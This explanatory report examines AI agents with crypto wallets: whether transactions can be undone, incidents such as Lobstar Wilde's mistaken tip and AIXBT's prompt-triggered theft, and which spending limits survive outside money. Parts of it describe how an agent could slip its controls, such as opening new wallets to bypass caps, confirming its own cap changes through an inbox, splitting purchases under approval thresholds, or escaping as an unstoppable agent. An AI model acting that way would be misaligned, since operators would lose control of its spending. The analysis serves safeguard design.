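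Allen and colleagues take the later levels seriously, and in the same survey they warn of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" that nobody can shut down. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or it might escape from a controlled environment. In their definition, a crypto wallet is an optional addition. They leave open how anyone would detect or stop such an agent on decentralized infrastructure, where no single party has the authority to intervene.

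The warning is consistent with their dismissal of the wallet-sellers' claim. It concerns where the agent runs, and the wallet matters because it can pay to rent a server. The warning also fits Marino and Juels's use of "Autonomy", which is less surprising given that Juels worked on both papers. In the pyramid scheme, nobody can stop the contract, but the agent that wrote it may be running on a rented server that its operator, or the company that owns the server, can switch off in a minute.

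## Which blockchain transactions can be undone?

Switching off an agent prevents further payments but doesn't reverse those it has already made. Once a blockchain transaction is final, it almost certainly stays on the ledger permanently. A second transaction can return the money if the recipient agrees or if someone else has the power to move the asset. Neither kind of return has been reported after the two best-documented losses by AI agents, Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip and the theft of ether from AIXBT.

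### From signature to finality

After a wallet signs a payment and sends it to the network, the payment is pending until one of the network's computers puts it in a block. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the sender can often cancel a pending payment by signing a replacement that spends the same money and offers a higher fee. This helps only if the sender notices the mistake within seconds or minutes.

Finality is the point after which nobody can in practice remove a transaction from the blockchain. How long a transaction takes to reach finality depends on how the network agrees on new blocks.

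| Blockchain | Time between blocks | Time to finality |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | About 10 minutes | No fixed point, but many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour |
| Ethereum | 12 seconds | Normally about 15 minutes |
| Solana | 0.2 seconds | About 0.15 seconds, as a target |

Ethereum's validators propose blocks and vote on them, and must lock up ether as a deposit to take part. Under the system Ethereum adopted in 2022, voting runs in rounds of 6.4 minutes. A block normally becomes final after two more rounds, once validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits have backed it. To finalise a conflicting block, validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to break the voting rules in a way that anyone could prove, and the network would then destroy their deposits.

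Solana validators also vote. They switched to a faster voting system on 21 October 2026, according to the infrastructure company Chainstack. Diachuk (2026), in *Solana Alpenglow is live*, writes that the network aims to agree on a block in 150 milliseconds, but that a sender may wait longer for a transaction to go through. Before the switch, finality took 12.8 seconds, according to Helius' *Alpenglow*. Lobstar Wilde's transfer in February 2026 therefore took about that long to become final, and the same transfer today could be final before a person saw it.

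### Why each Bitcoin block makes reversal harder

Bitcoin relies on computers called miners instead of a vote by validators. Miners compete to add each block by solving a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. Every block includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who changes an old block must redo the puzzle for that block and all later ones. The network accepts whichever valid chain took the most computing work.

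To take back a payment, an attacker would secretly build a rival chain that branches off just before the payment and includes a transaction sending the same coins somewhere else. If the rival chain overtakes the public one, the network adopts it and the payment disappears. Attackers can only take back their own payments this way, because they can't forge other people's signatures.

Suppose the attacker has a share q of the network's computing power and everyone else has p = 1 − q. If q is smaller than p and the attacker is z blocks behind, then

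**chance of ever catching up = (q / p)^z**

An attacker with 10% of the computing power has q / p = 1/9, so each additional block divides the chance by nine.

The recipient doesn't know how many blocks the attacker has already found in secret, so the calculation has to average over the possibilities. In the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, Nakamoto, calculated that an attacker with 10% of the computing power has a 0.02428% chance (about 1 in 4,100) of reversing a payment once six blocks have followed it. Nakamoto treated the public chain's blocks as arriving exactly on schedule. Allowing for random timing raises the chance to about 0.059%, or 1 in 1,700, which is still small.

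An attacker with at least half the network's computing power will eventually catch up, so waiting for six blocks is safe only if nobody controls that much. An operator who wanted to undo an agent's mistake would also have to outpace the rest of the network, which would cost far more than any known agent loss.

### How cards and banks take money back

A cardholder who disputes a purchase can ask their bank for a chargeback. The bank claims the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, but the outcome depends on the card network's rules, so the money can go back without the merchant's consent.

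Recalling a bank transfer is less reliable. The sender's bank asks the recipient's bank to return the money, and if it has already reached the recipient's account, the recipient often has to agree. If the recipient has withdrawn it, there may be nothing left to return. Money sent to a fraudster by bank transfer can therefore be about as hard to recover as crypto.

Nakamoto wanted to avoid such disputes, arguing that they raise costs and force merchants to ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need. An irreversible payment protects a seller from a buyer who takes the goods and then cancels the payment. To protect buyers, Nakamoto suggested escrow, in which someone holds the payment until the goods arrive.

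When a bank reverses a payment, it keeps the original entry and adds a second one in the opposite direction. A blockchain can record a refund in the same way. A bank can sometimes add the second entry against the recipient's wishes, but on a blockchain it normally needs a signature from the original recipient's key.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Marino and Juels give immutability as one reason crypto could make AI agents more harmful. They quote a statement that crypto transactions "cannot be changed or reversed" and conclude that some harms from agents could be impossible to undo. But "irreversible" can refer to the ledger entry, the loss of the money, or the effects of whatever the money bought.

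The quotation is right about the ledger entry but overstates the loss of money, because recipients sometimes return it. In May 2026 someone tricked Grok, a chatbot on X, into passing a payment instruction to a trading bot, which sent away three billion tokens called DRB. Their reported value ranges from $150,000 in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) to $200,000 in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The trading bot's developers said about 80% of the funds had come back. According to TodayOnChain, a group linked to the token objected that the attacker offered to return money only after people had obtained his personal details.

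Larger thefts have ended in a similar way. In 2023 someone stole about $197 million from the lending service Euler Finance. Euler offered to let the thief keep 10% and threatened to pay $1 million for information if the thief didn't return the rest. The thief apologised and returned money in instalments, including $102 million in ether, according to The Block's *Euler hacker returns $31 million, marking end to ‘recoverable funds’*.

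Police can recover money too, though slowly. ThaiCERT's *U.S. Seizes Over $31 Million in Crypto from Uranium Finance Hack* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US government seized $31 million of the more than $53 million that hackers had taken from Uranium Finance four years earlier. In all these cases the original transfer is still on the ledger, and the pressure worked on people who had reputations to protect or could go to prison.

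A refund can't undo the effects of a purchase. After its mistake, Lobstar Wilde set strangers tasks such as writing poems and visiting landmarks, and sent tokens worth roughly $500 to people who proved they had done them. Returning the tokens would not have undone the visits. Similarly, an agent that rents a server to send spam can't unsend the spam by getting its money back. This is true whether the agent pays by card or in crypto.

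### Who can move money without the recipient's key?

Several groups can sometimes take or block crypto against the wishes of the person who holds the key.

| Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most of a blockchain's users | Adopt software that changes balances | Almost impossible to organise for a small loss |
| The council that governs some networks | Change the network's code and move assets | Many networks have no such council |
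| A stablecoin's issuer | Freeze the coins | Fails if the thief swaps them first |
| An exchange | Freeze a customer's account | The money has to arrive there |
| A smart contract's administrator | Pause or redirect payments | The code has to allow it |

**A blockchain's users.** In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether. The ether was worth $50 million to $60 million at the time, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, by the law firm Travers Smith. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do.

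In July most of them adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The software changed who held the ether from a chosen block onward. The theft is still in the old blocks, although people often call the change rewriting history. Some users refused to install the software and continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins. An operator can't expect thousands of people to split a blockchain to reverse an agent's $100,000 mistake.

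Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member security council that can change the network's code if nine members sign. In April 2026, thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. Three days after the theft, the council temporarily changed the code so that it could send a transaction as if the thieves had signed it. It moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from their address and restored the old code in the same step.

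That was about a quarter of the stolen value, and getting it to the victims took longer. Investigators suspected a North Korean group of the theft, and in May a US court stopped Arbitrum from moving the ether because creditors with earlier judgments against North Korea had claimed it. Arbitrum's members voted 91% in favour of releasing it for the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). A judge allowed a transfer, but the freeze would still apply to the money once the recipient had it, as yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

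The issuers of USDC and Tether, two large stablecoins, can block an address from moving their coins. A freeze doesn't return the money by itself, but some issuers can also cancel coins and create replacements for the victim. Thieves know this and act quickly, so an issuer that waits for a court order or a police request will often be too late. After attackers took $49.52 million in USDC from a company called Infini, they swapped it for Dai, a stablecoin with no freeze function, and then for ether, according to Live Bitcoin News.

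According to Travers Smith, the standard way to recover stolen crypto is to trace it on the ledger until it reaches a company that holds it for a customer, such as an exchange, and intercept it there. A thief can defeat this method by avoiding such companies. The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. In early March, its head said that only 3% had been frozen and 20% could no longer be traced, according to ForkLog.

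**Contract administrators.** The author of a smart contract can include a function that pauses payments or returns them. Sometimes a contract allows this by accident. After hackers stole about $320 million from a service called Wormhole in 2022, some of the money ended up in a financial application called Oasis. An English court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known flaw in its code to withdraw the money.

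Attackers can also steal the power to reverse payments. They befriended people who worked on Drift, an exchange on Solana, and tricked its security council into approving transactions in advance that gave them administrative control. They then removed the limits on withdrawals and, on 1 April 2026, took about $285 million in twelve minutes. An operator who adds a recovery function to an agent's contract has to protect the key to that function at least as carefully as the agent's own key.

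### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip

On Friday 20 February 2026, Nik Pash announced that he had given the agent Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in SOL to turn into $1 million, and had told it to make no mistakes. The agent made its most famous mistake that Sunday. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes the software failure behind it. The name of one tool exceeded a character limit, which crashed the session before the software saved the agent's recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record that strangers had given it 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens.

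That gap in its memory is why it mistook the gifted tokens for the small tip it had just bought, and sent them all.

Reports differ on nearly every amount. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026) gives the value shown with the transaction, while *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) distinguishes the value at the time of the transfer from a later value.

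| Amount | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | The agent, in a post | Intended tip |
| $100 | Marino and Juels | Intended tip |
| $300 to $320 | SolanaFloor | Intended tip |
| About $40,000 | SolanaFloor, Godbole and Oramas | What the recipient got by selling |
| About $250,000 | The agent and Oramas | Paper value at the transfer |
| $441,788 | Godbole | Paper value shown with the transaction |
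| About $450,000 | Pash | Paper value |
| Almost $550,000 | SolanaFloor | Paper value after the price rose further |

The intended tip was probably about $300. Four SOL were worth about $320, and according to Pash, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for the man. The agent's "four dollars" seems to be a mistake for four SOL.

The larger figures are harder to reconcile, because the same transfer is valued at both $250,000 and $441,788. The ledger records how many tokens moved but not their dollar value, and websites that display the transaction may convert it at a later price, which could explain the difference. The recipient's proceeds fit the lower value better, since the formula for a standard pump.fun pool predicts proceeds of about $61,000 from a holding worth $250,000 and $87,000 from one worth $441,000.

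But Godbole reported on Monday morning that LOBSTAR had risen 32% in 24 hours to $0.01099, so its price a day earlier must have been about $0.0083, which makes 53 million tokens worth about $441,000. Either figure could be right, depending on the price at the exact time of the transfer. Both overstate the loss, because Pash couldn't have sold the tokens quickly for close to either amount.

No report mentions the recipient giving anything back. He sold the tokens within about 15 minutes, so other traders owned them before most people had heard of the mistake. Many legal systems require people to repay money they receive by mistake, so Pash might have had a claim if he could have identified the man. A court could have ordered the man to pay, but it couldn't have cancelled the transfer or the later sales.

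The agent's wallet recovered anyway, because the attention pushed the token's market value to about $13 million and brought in enough extra fees from other people's trades to cover the loss. The recovery didn't depend on getting any of the lost money back.

Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. One pointed out that the recipient had sent his proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000, but that is weak evidence of a hoax. The ledger shows addresses, not names, so readers can't tell from it whether the recipient knew Pash. Pash gave a detailed technical explanation and said the error had cost real money, but the attention also benefited his agent.

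### AIXBT's stolen ether

AIXBT, the agent that posts trading tips, sent about 55 ether to an attacker on 18 March 2025 after two malicious replies, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH after hacker gained* (2025). The ether was real money, although it came from what the project called a simulation wallet, which AIXBT used to build model portfolios.

The account's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, blamed unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block thought the attacker had also coaxed the agent with social media posts. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) describes a dashboard break-in followed by malicious prompts that triggered the payment.

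The simplest explanation is that the attacker broke into the dashboard and used it to give the agent orders. If so, a model better at spotting tricks in public messages might not have helped, because the orders came through a channel the agent had reason to trust. The project hadn't published a detailed technical account when the press covered the theft, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

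The reported figures for the AIXBT theft are consistent. The 55 ether were valued at $100,000, or about $1,800 each. Ether is also easy to sell near its market price, so the attacker could keep almost all of that value. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens got $40,000 for them, although their paper value was up to $450,000. The AIXBT theft was reported as the smaller loss, but the attacker probably got more than twice as much spendable money.

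There is no report that any of the stolen ether was recovered. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which protected what was left. AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% that day, so its holders also lost money, although the theft may not have caused the whole fall.

### When an experiment ends

Software developers usually run tests in an environment they can reset. If a program deletes the wrong files, they restore a saved copy and try again. When an agent has a wallet, the operator can restore the agent's model, memory and files, but the wallet stays as the last run left it.

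This mismatch can cause errors of its own. Lobstar Wilde's crash wiped its memory of the gifted tokens but left them in its wallet. A researcher who resets an agent between trials could, in the same way, leave it with notes that don't match its wallet balance.

A mistaken payment also outlasts the trial, because researchers can't correct it unless the recipient cooperates. If they run the trial again from the same address, the second run starts under different conditions. Strangers can look up what the agent did the first time, and some of them may have come back because it gave money away.

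Test networks avoid this problem. They work like ordinary blockchains, but their tokens have no value, and a researcher can run a private copy and restart it at will. They are useful for testing whether an agent can sign a transaction correctly, but less so for testing how it handles the fans, speculators and thieves that real money attracts.

Unwanted gifts can't be undone either. If the operator of the $500 agent from the earlier example sends back the stranger's $1 million in tokens, gifts and spending in the identity each rise by $1 million, and the balance returns to where it was, minus a small fee. But the ledger still shows both transfers, so anyone promoting the token can cite the first as proof that a well-known agent held it and leave out the second.

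Returning a gift can also go wrong. If the giver sent it from an exchange, many customers may share the sending address, and tokens sent back there may never reach the giver. If the agent noticed the million dollars before they were returned, it may already have changed its plans. The operator can delete the agent's memory of the gift, but that also changes the experiment.

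## Which funding limits hold when outsiders can add money?

An operator who can't block donations to an agent can still cap its spending, because the cap applies to all outgoing money, whatever its source. A small endowment no longer limits the agent's funds once anyone else pays in. The agent wallets that Coinbase and Base offer in 2026 let owners limit outgoing payments but don't stop strangers from paying in.

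### Six limits against four events

The table shows whether each of six limits holds when the agent receives an unrequested gift, a stranger launches a token, the agent launches a token, or something the agent already owns rises sharply in price. A limit "holds" if it still restricts the agent as much as the operator intended.

| Limit | Unrequested gift | Stranger's token | Agent's own token | Price rise |
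|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small endowment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the money is in stablecoins |
| Spending cap | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, if the cap is in dollars |
| Balance cap with automatic removal | Holds, if removal is fast | Fails against steady fees | Fails against steady fees | Holds, if removal is fast |
| List of permitted assets and payees | Holds, unless the gift is a permitted asset | Holds, unless fees arrive in a permitted asset | Holds, if no launch service is on the list | Holds, if the list has only stablecoins |
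| Approval by several signers | Holds while they refuse | Holds while they refuse | Holds while they refuse | Holds while they refuse |
| No crypto wallet | Holds against tokens, but not gift codes | Holds | Holds, unless the agent makes a wallet | Holds |

A small endowment does not limit what an agent can receive from gifts or token fees. When cryptocurrency prices rise, the endowment stays small only if the operator paid it in dollars or stablecoins.

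A spending cap works whatever the source of the money. Launching a token on pump.fun costs less than $2, so a cap of $50 a day won't stop an agent from launching one, but it will stop the agent from quickly spending the fees it earns from the token. The cap should be in dollars, because the value of a cap set in cryptocurrency changes with the price. A sample rule in Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, a guide for developers, lets a wallet send up to 1 ether at a time to one approved address. That was about $2,300 in April 2026, and it would double if ether's price did. The rule also needs a daily total, because an agent could send 1 ether a hundred times.

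A balance cap requires a program that watches the wallet and moves anything above the cap to an address the agent doesn't control. This removes the excess from a single gift or a price gain, provided the program acts before the agent does. It works less well against trading fees, which keep arriving, because the cap limits how much the agent can save but not its total spending. An agent that earns $100 an hour in fees and spends it immediately can spend $2,400 a day without ever exceeding a $500 cap.

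The program also has to value the wallet. If it uses market prices, a stranger can send the agent a worthless token, push up its price with a few small purchases, and make the wallet look far over its cap. The program might then remove the agent's real money and leave the worthless tokens. It is safer to remove every unfamiliar token, whatever its price, and apply the cap only to assets that sell for close to their quoted price.

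A list of permitted assets and payees makes most gifts unusable. If an agent may only pay three named suppliers in USDC, it can't sell a donated memecoin or launch a token, because no trading pool is on the list. The crypto company Ripple applies a similar rule by default in its custody product. A new wallet can receive deposits, but it can't send an asset until the owner writes a policy for that asset and approves the destination. Such a list doesn't help if a stranger sends USDC, or if token fees arrive in a currency the agent may spend.

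Requiring approval from several signers works against all four events as long as the signers refuse. But it sets no fixed limit on the amount, so its strictness depends on the signers. For example, Truth Terminal's finance committee approved a $25 million sale. Signers who own the same token as the agent may also profit from what they approve.

An agent with no crypto wallet can't receive tokens or hold any that might rise in price, but a stranger could still buy a gift card and send the agent the code as text. Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, a guide to connecting AI assistants to a crypto wallet, describes a service called Bitrefill that sells gift cards for USDC. The guide classes the redemption codes as bearer credentials, meaning that anyone who has a code can use it.

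An agent that can run code can also create a new wallet address and ask people to pay into it. A cap on one wallet doesn't apply to a second, so the agent can get around every limit in the table that depends on a particular wallet. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict the agent's tools and internet access as well as its money.

### The $500 agent after the gift

In the earlier example, the agent had $400 left on the third morning, when a stranger sent it tokens worth $1 million on paper. Suppose those tokens would sell for $20,000 and no more money arrives. The table shows the most the agent could spend from then on under each kind of limit, if the operator used only that one.

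| Limit | In one day | In 30 days | What happens to the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 endowment only | $20,400 | $20,400 | The agent can sell them all |
| $50 a day | $50 | $1,500 | The agent sells some when it needs money |
| $50 a day and $500 in total | $50 | $400 | They stay in the wallet, and the agent can't spend the proceeds |
| $500 balance cap | $500 | $500 | The program removes all but $100 worth |
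| USDC and approved payees only | $400 | $400 | They stay in the wallet, and the agent can't sell them |
| Approval by two people | Nothing without approval, $20,400 with it | Nothing without approval, $20,400 with it | The two people decide |
| No crypto wallet | $400 | $400 | They never reach the agent |

With only the daily cap, the agent can spend almost four times its balance before the gift in a month, and the money would last 408 days. Adding a cap on total spending makes the agent stop after eight more days, as originally planned. An expiry date can also limit total spending. Users who connect a Coinbase wallet through AWS, Amazon's cloud service, give an agent permission to sign transactions for 7, 30, 60 or 90 days. With a cap of $50 a day, a 7-day permission limits spending to $350 unless the user renews it.

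An operator may not notice that a cap is too high until a gift arrives. Circle, the company that issues USDC, gives developers a sample command that caps an agent's transfers at $100 each, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. With those settings, the $500 agent would run out of money long before it reached the monthly cap, but after the gift it could spend $5,000 in a month.

Circle's caps also count only stablecoin transfers, so they wouldn't have stopped a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's, which was a transfer of memecoins. A list of approved contracts could have stopped it.

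### What agent wallets let an operator restrict

Coinbase, the exchange that created the Base network, offers wallets that differ mainly in how often a person has to approve payments. With the strictest, which Coinbase calls Wallet MCP and Base calls Base MCP, an assistant such as Claude prepares each transaction and the owner opens a link to review and approve it. The assistant can also use built-in instructions for three launch services to prepare token launches, so the owner's approval is the main barrier to an agent launching its own token. A single approval can cover several transactions, which makes it easier for the owner to miss one.

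Approving every payment is also slow, and Coinbase acknowledges that the requirement makes the product better suited to larger purchases. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, agents bought data for as little as a tenth of a cent, and few people would want to approve each of those payments.

Coinbase's Agentic Wallet lets an agent make payments without asking for approval. The owner can cap each transaction and each session, according to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, but a session cap limits a month's spending only if the owner also limits the number of sessions. In one version, only the owner can change the caps. The agent in that version can pay for online services, but it can't send money to an address of its choice or start a purchase of more USDC. The purchase restriction limits how the agent can add money, but it doesn't stop a stranger from sending tokens to the wallet.

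Coinbase advertises another version in which the agent can send money, trade tokens and charge other agents for its services, so income from outsiders is part of the product. Agents on Base more broadly gained new wallet access in November 2026 that also lets them receive funds as well as spend them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*.

Developers who want tighter control can write their own rules with the Policy Engine. It checks each transaction against the rules in order, applies the first one that matches, and rejects any transaction that matches none. It covers only what the wallet signs, sends or swaps, so it can't block a deposit.

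Coinbase for Agents, a separate account launched in June 2026, lets the owner confine an agent to an isolated portfolio, which protects the owner's other holdings. At launch, Coinbase was still promising precise rules on trade size and on what an agent could interact with (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*).

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, released in November 2026 to some US subscribers, uses ordinary payment cards. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the user reviews each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, and the charge goes to the user's real card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the card's protections still apply to eligible disputes.

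Strangers can't add money to an agent's funds through ChatGPT Wallet, because it has no balance to pay into. The agent has no funds of its own and spends the user's money, up to whatever the card allows, with the user's approval as the limit. OpenAI expects to let users delegate purchases later, within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Those settings would then have to limit the agent's spending in place of the user's approval.

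OpenAI has a separate "wallet balance" that does accept gifts. People can buy a gift card for a friend, who can spend the credit on things like subscriptions. Unlike a token transfer, the gift takes effect only when the friend redeems the card.

The financial company Mercury sells something closer to the $50-a-day rule. The owner sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit on a card made for the agent, and only a person can raise it, according to Mercury's *Agent cards*. If a stranger paid $1 million into the owner's account, the agent's limit would stay the same.

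Any such limit is only as secure as the process for changing it. Circle asks customers to confirm a new cap with a code sent by email, so an agent that could read the inbox could confirm the change itself. This is realistic, since one service that works with Wallet MCP gives agents their own email accounts and a tool for extracting codes from messages.

### Marino and Juels's safeguards

Marino and Juels want researchers to study seven kinds of safeguard. Each has a cost, although the paper discusses few of these costs itself.

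| Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Test agents for harmful uses of crypto before release | Takes time, and tests with small sums may not predict behavior with large ones |
| Limit crypto funding and spending | Blocks useful purchases above the limit |
| Require signatures from people or more trusted agents | Delays payments, and a second agent may make the same mistake |
| Make transactions reversible | Sellers can lose a payment after delivering the goods |
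| Build kill switches into smart contracts | Whoever controls the switch can stop honest contracts too |
| Monitor blockchains for signs of agents | Raises false alarms and reduces privacy |
| Ask a person to approve unusual transactions | People may approve without checking |

Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might deceive people into "rubber-stamp approval". One way to reduce this risk is to ask for approval less often. Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agent payments, describes approval thresholds that a consumer or business can set. An agent could get around a threshold by splitting a large purchase into small ones, unless a cap on total spending also applies.

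The paper also warns that the safeguards would lose other crypto users' support if they imposed "excessive controls", and recommends applying the safeguards only to agents. This recommendation conflicts with the paper's argument about anonymity, because an exchange can't tell which addresses belong to agents. The safeguards are therefore most practical for operators who want to limit their own agents, such as researchers, and hardest to apply when an operator hides that an address belongs to an agent.

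Limits on an official wallet also don't cover agents that learn to use crypto without being given one. Marino and Juels want developers to test every agent for that ability before release, even if they don't plan to give it money.

### Rules about gifts and endorsements

Operators can also adopt rules about how they and their agents behave. These rules take little effort to set up, but most are easy to get around.

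Keeping the agent's address private reduces gifts but does not prevent them. The agent may reveal it, as Truth Terminal did, and anyone the agent pays can see it and post it online.

A ban on endorsing tokens removes a promoter's main reason for sending them to an agent. But traders can treat almost anything as an endorsement, even Truth Terminal's question about "Russell". Never mentioning a token's name doesn't prevent this, because anyone can create a token named after something the agent has just written, as happened with GOAT.

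The operator can announce in advance where gifts will go. For example, an operator might promise to sell every gifted token on arrival and give the money to a named charity. This would make promotional gifts much less attractive, because a sale pushes the price down. By the constant-product rule, selling h tokens into a pool of T tokens changes the price as follows:

**new price / old price = (T / (T + h))²**

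If a promoter gave the agent 50 million tokens and the operator sold them into a newly opened pump.fun pool holding 207 million, the price would fall by about 35%. Other buyers would lose money, and the operator would be acting as the owner of the gift by selling it. Leaving the tokens untouched avoids both problems, but the promoter can keep advertising that a famous account holds them.

It helps to make the promise before any money arrives and to include a date, which Ayrey's pledge of his GOAT lacked.

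The operator can stop the trial when the balance reaches a set amount, such as $5,000. This gives people time to decide what to do before the agent uses the money. But it also lets a stranger end the trial by sending money, and if the rule counts tokens at their quoted price, a nearly worthless token could be enough. The operator can make this harder by counting only what the agent's assets would sell for, and by pausing the trial instead of ending it.

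### Tokens about an agent that has no wallet

None of these limits prevents strangers from profiting from an agent's fame. Someone could launch a token like GOAT about an agent that has only a prepaid card. Buyers could lose millions of dollars on the token while the agent's balance never rose above $500.

Those traders would also have a reason to influence what the agent writes, since they can profit from a well-timed post without access to its wallet.

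To reduce this risk, the operator has to control the agent's public statements as well as its money. The operator can state in the account's profile that the project has no token, and can have a person review posts before they go out. The most reliable option is to give the agent no public account, but that rules out experiments that need an audience, such as AI Village's fundraisers.

### When the experiment is about money

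Some researchers give an agent money to see what it does with it, and strict limits can distort the results. If the OpenLife researchers had removed all income from strangers, their agents would have had no reason to earn. An agent that learns its balance always drops back to $500 may stop trying to earn, or may rush to spend any extra money before it is removed, in which case the researchers would be measuring its response to their rule.

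Operators who remove outside money from an agent's wallet can spare some of its earnings by treating sales differently from gifts. If the agent sells through a shop with fixed prices and order numbers, a program can keep the payments that match orders and remove the rest. The shop would also need a limit on sales, because a stranger could disguise a $50,000 gift as an order for 10,000 copies of a $5 book.

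To study how an agent behaves when it becomes rich, researchers have to let it keep the money. A cap on total spending probably interferes least with this. An agent with a million dollars and a $500 cap can still see the full balance and make plans for it, but can spend only $500 on them. The agent may still behave differently once it discovers the cap. A simulated balance removes the financial risk, but the agent may work out that the money isn't real.

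Researchers who want an agent to spend large sums freely therefore have to limit harm in some other way, such as restricting whom it can trade with. Anthropic did this by limiting Project Deal to its own employees.
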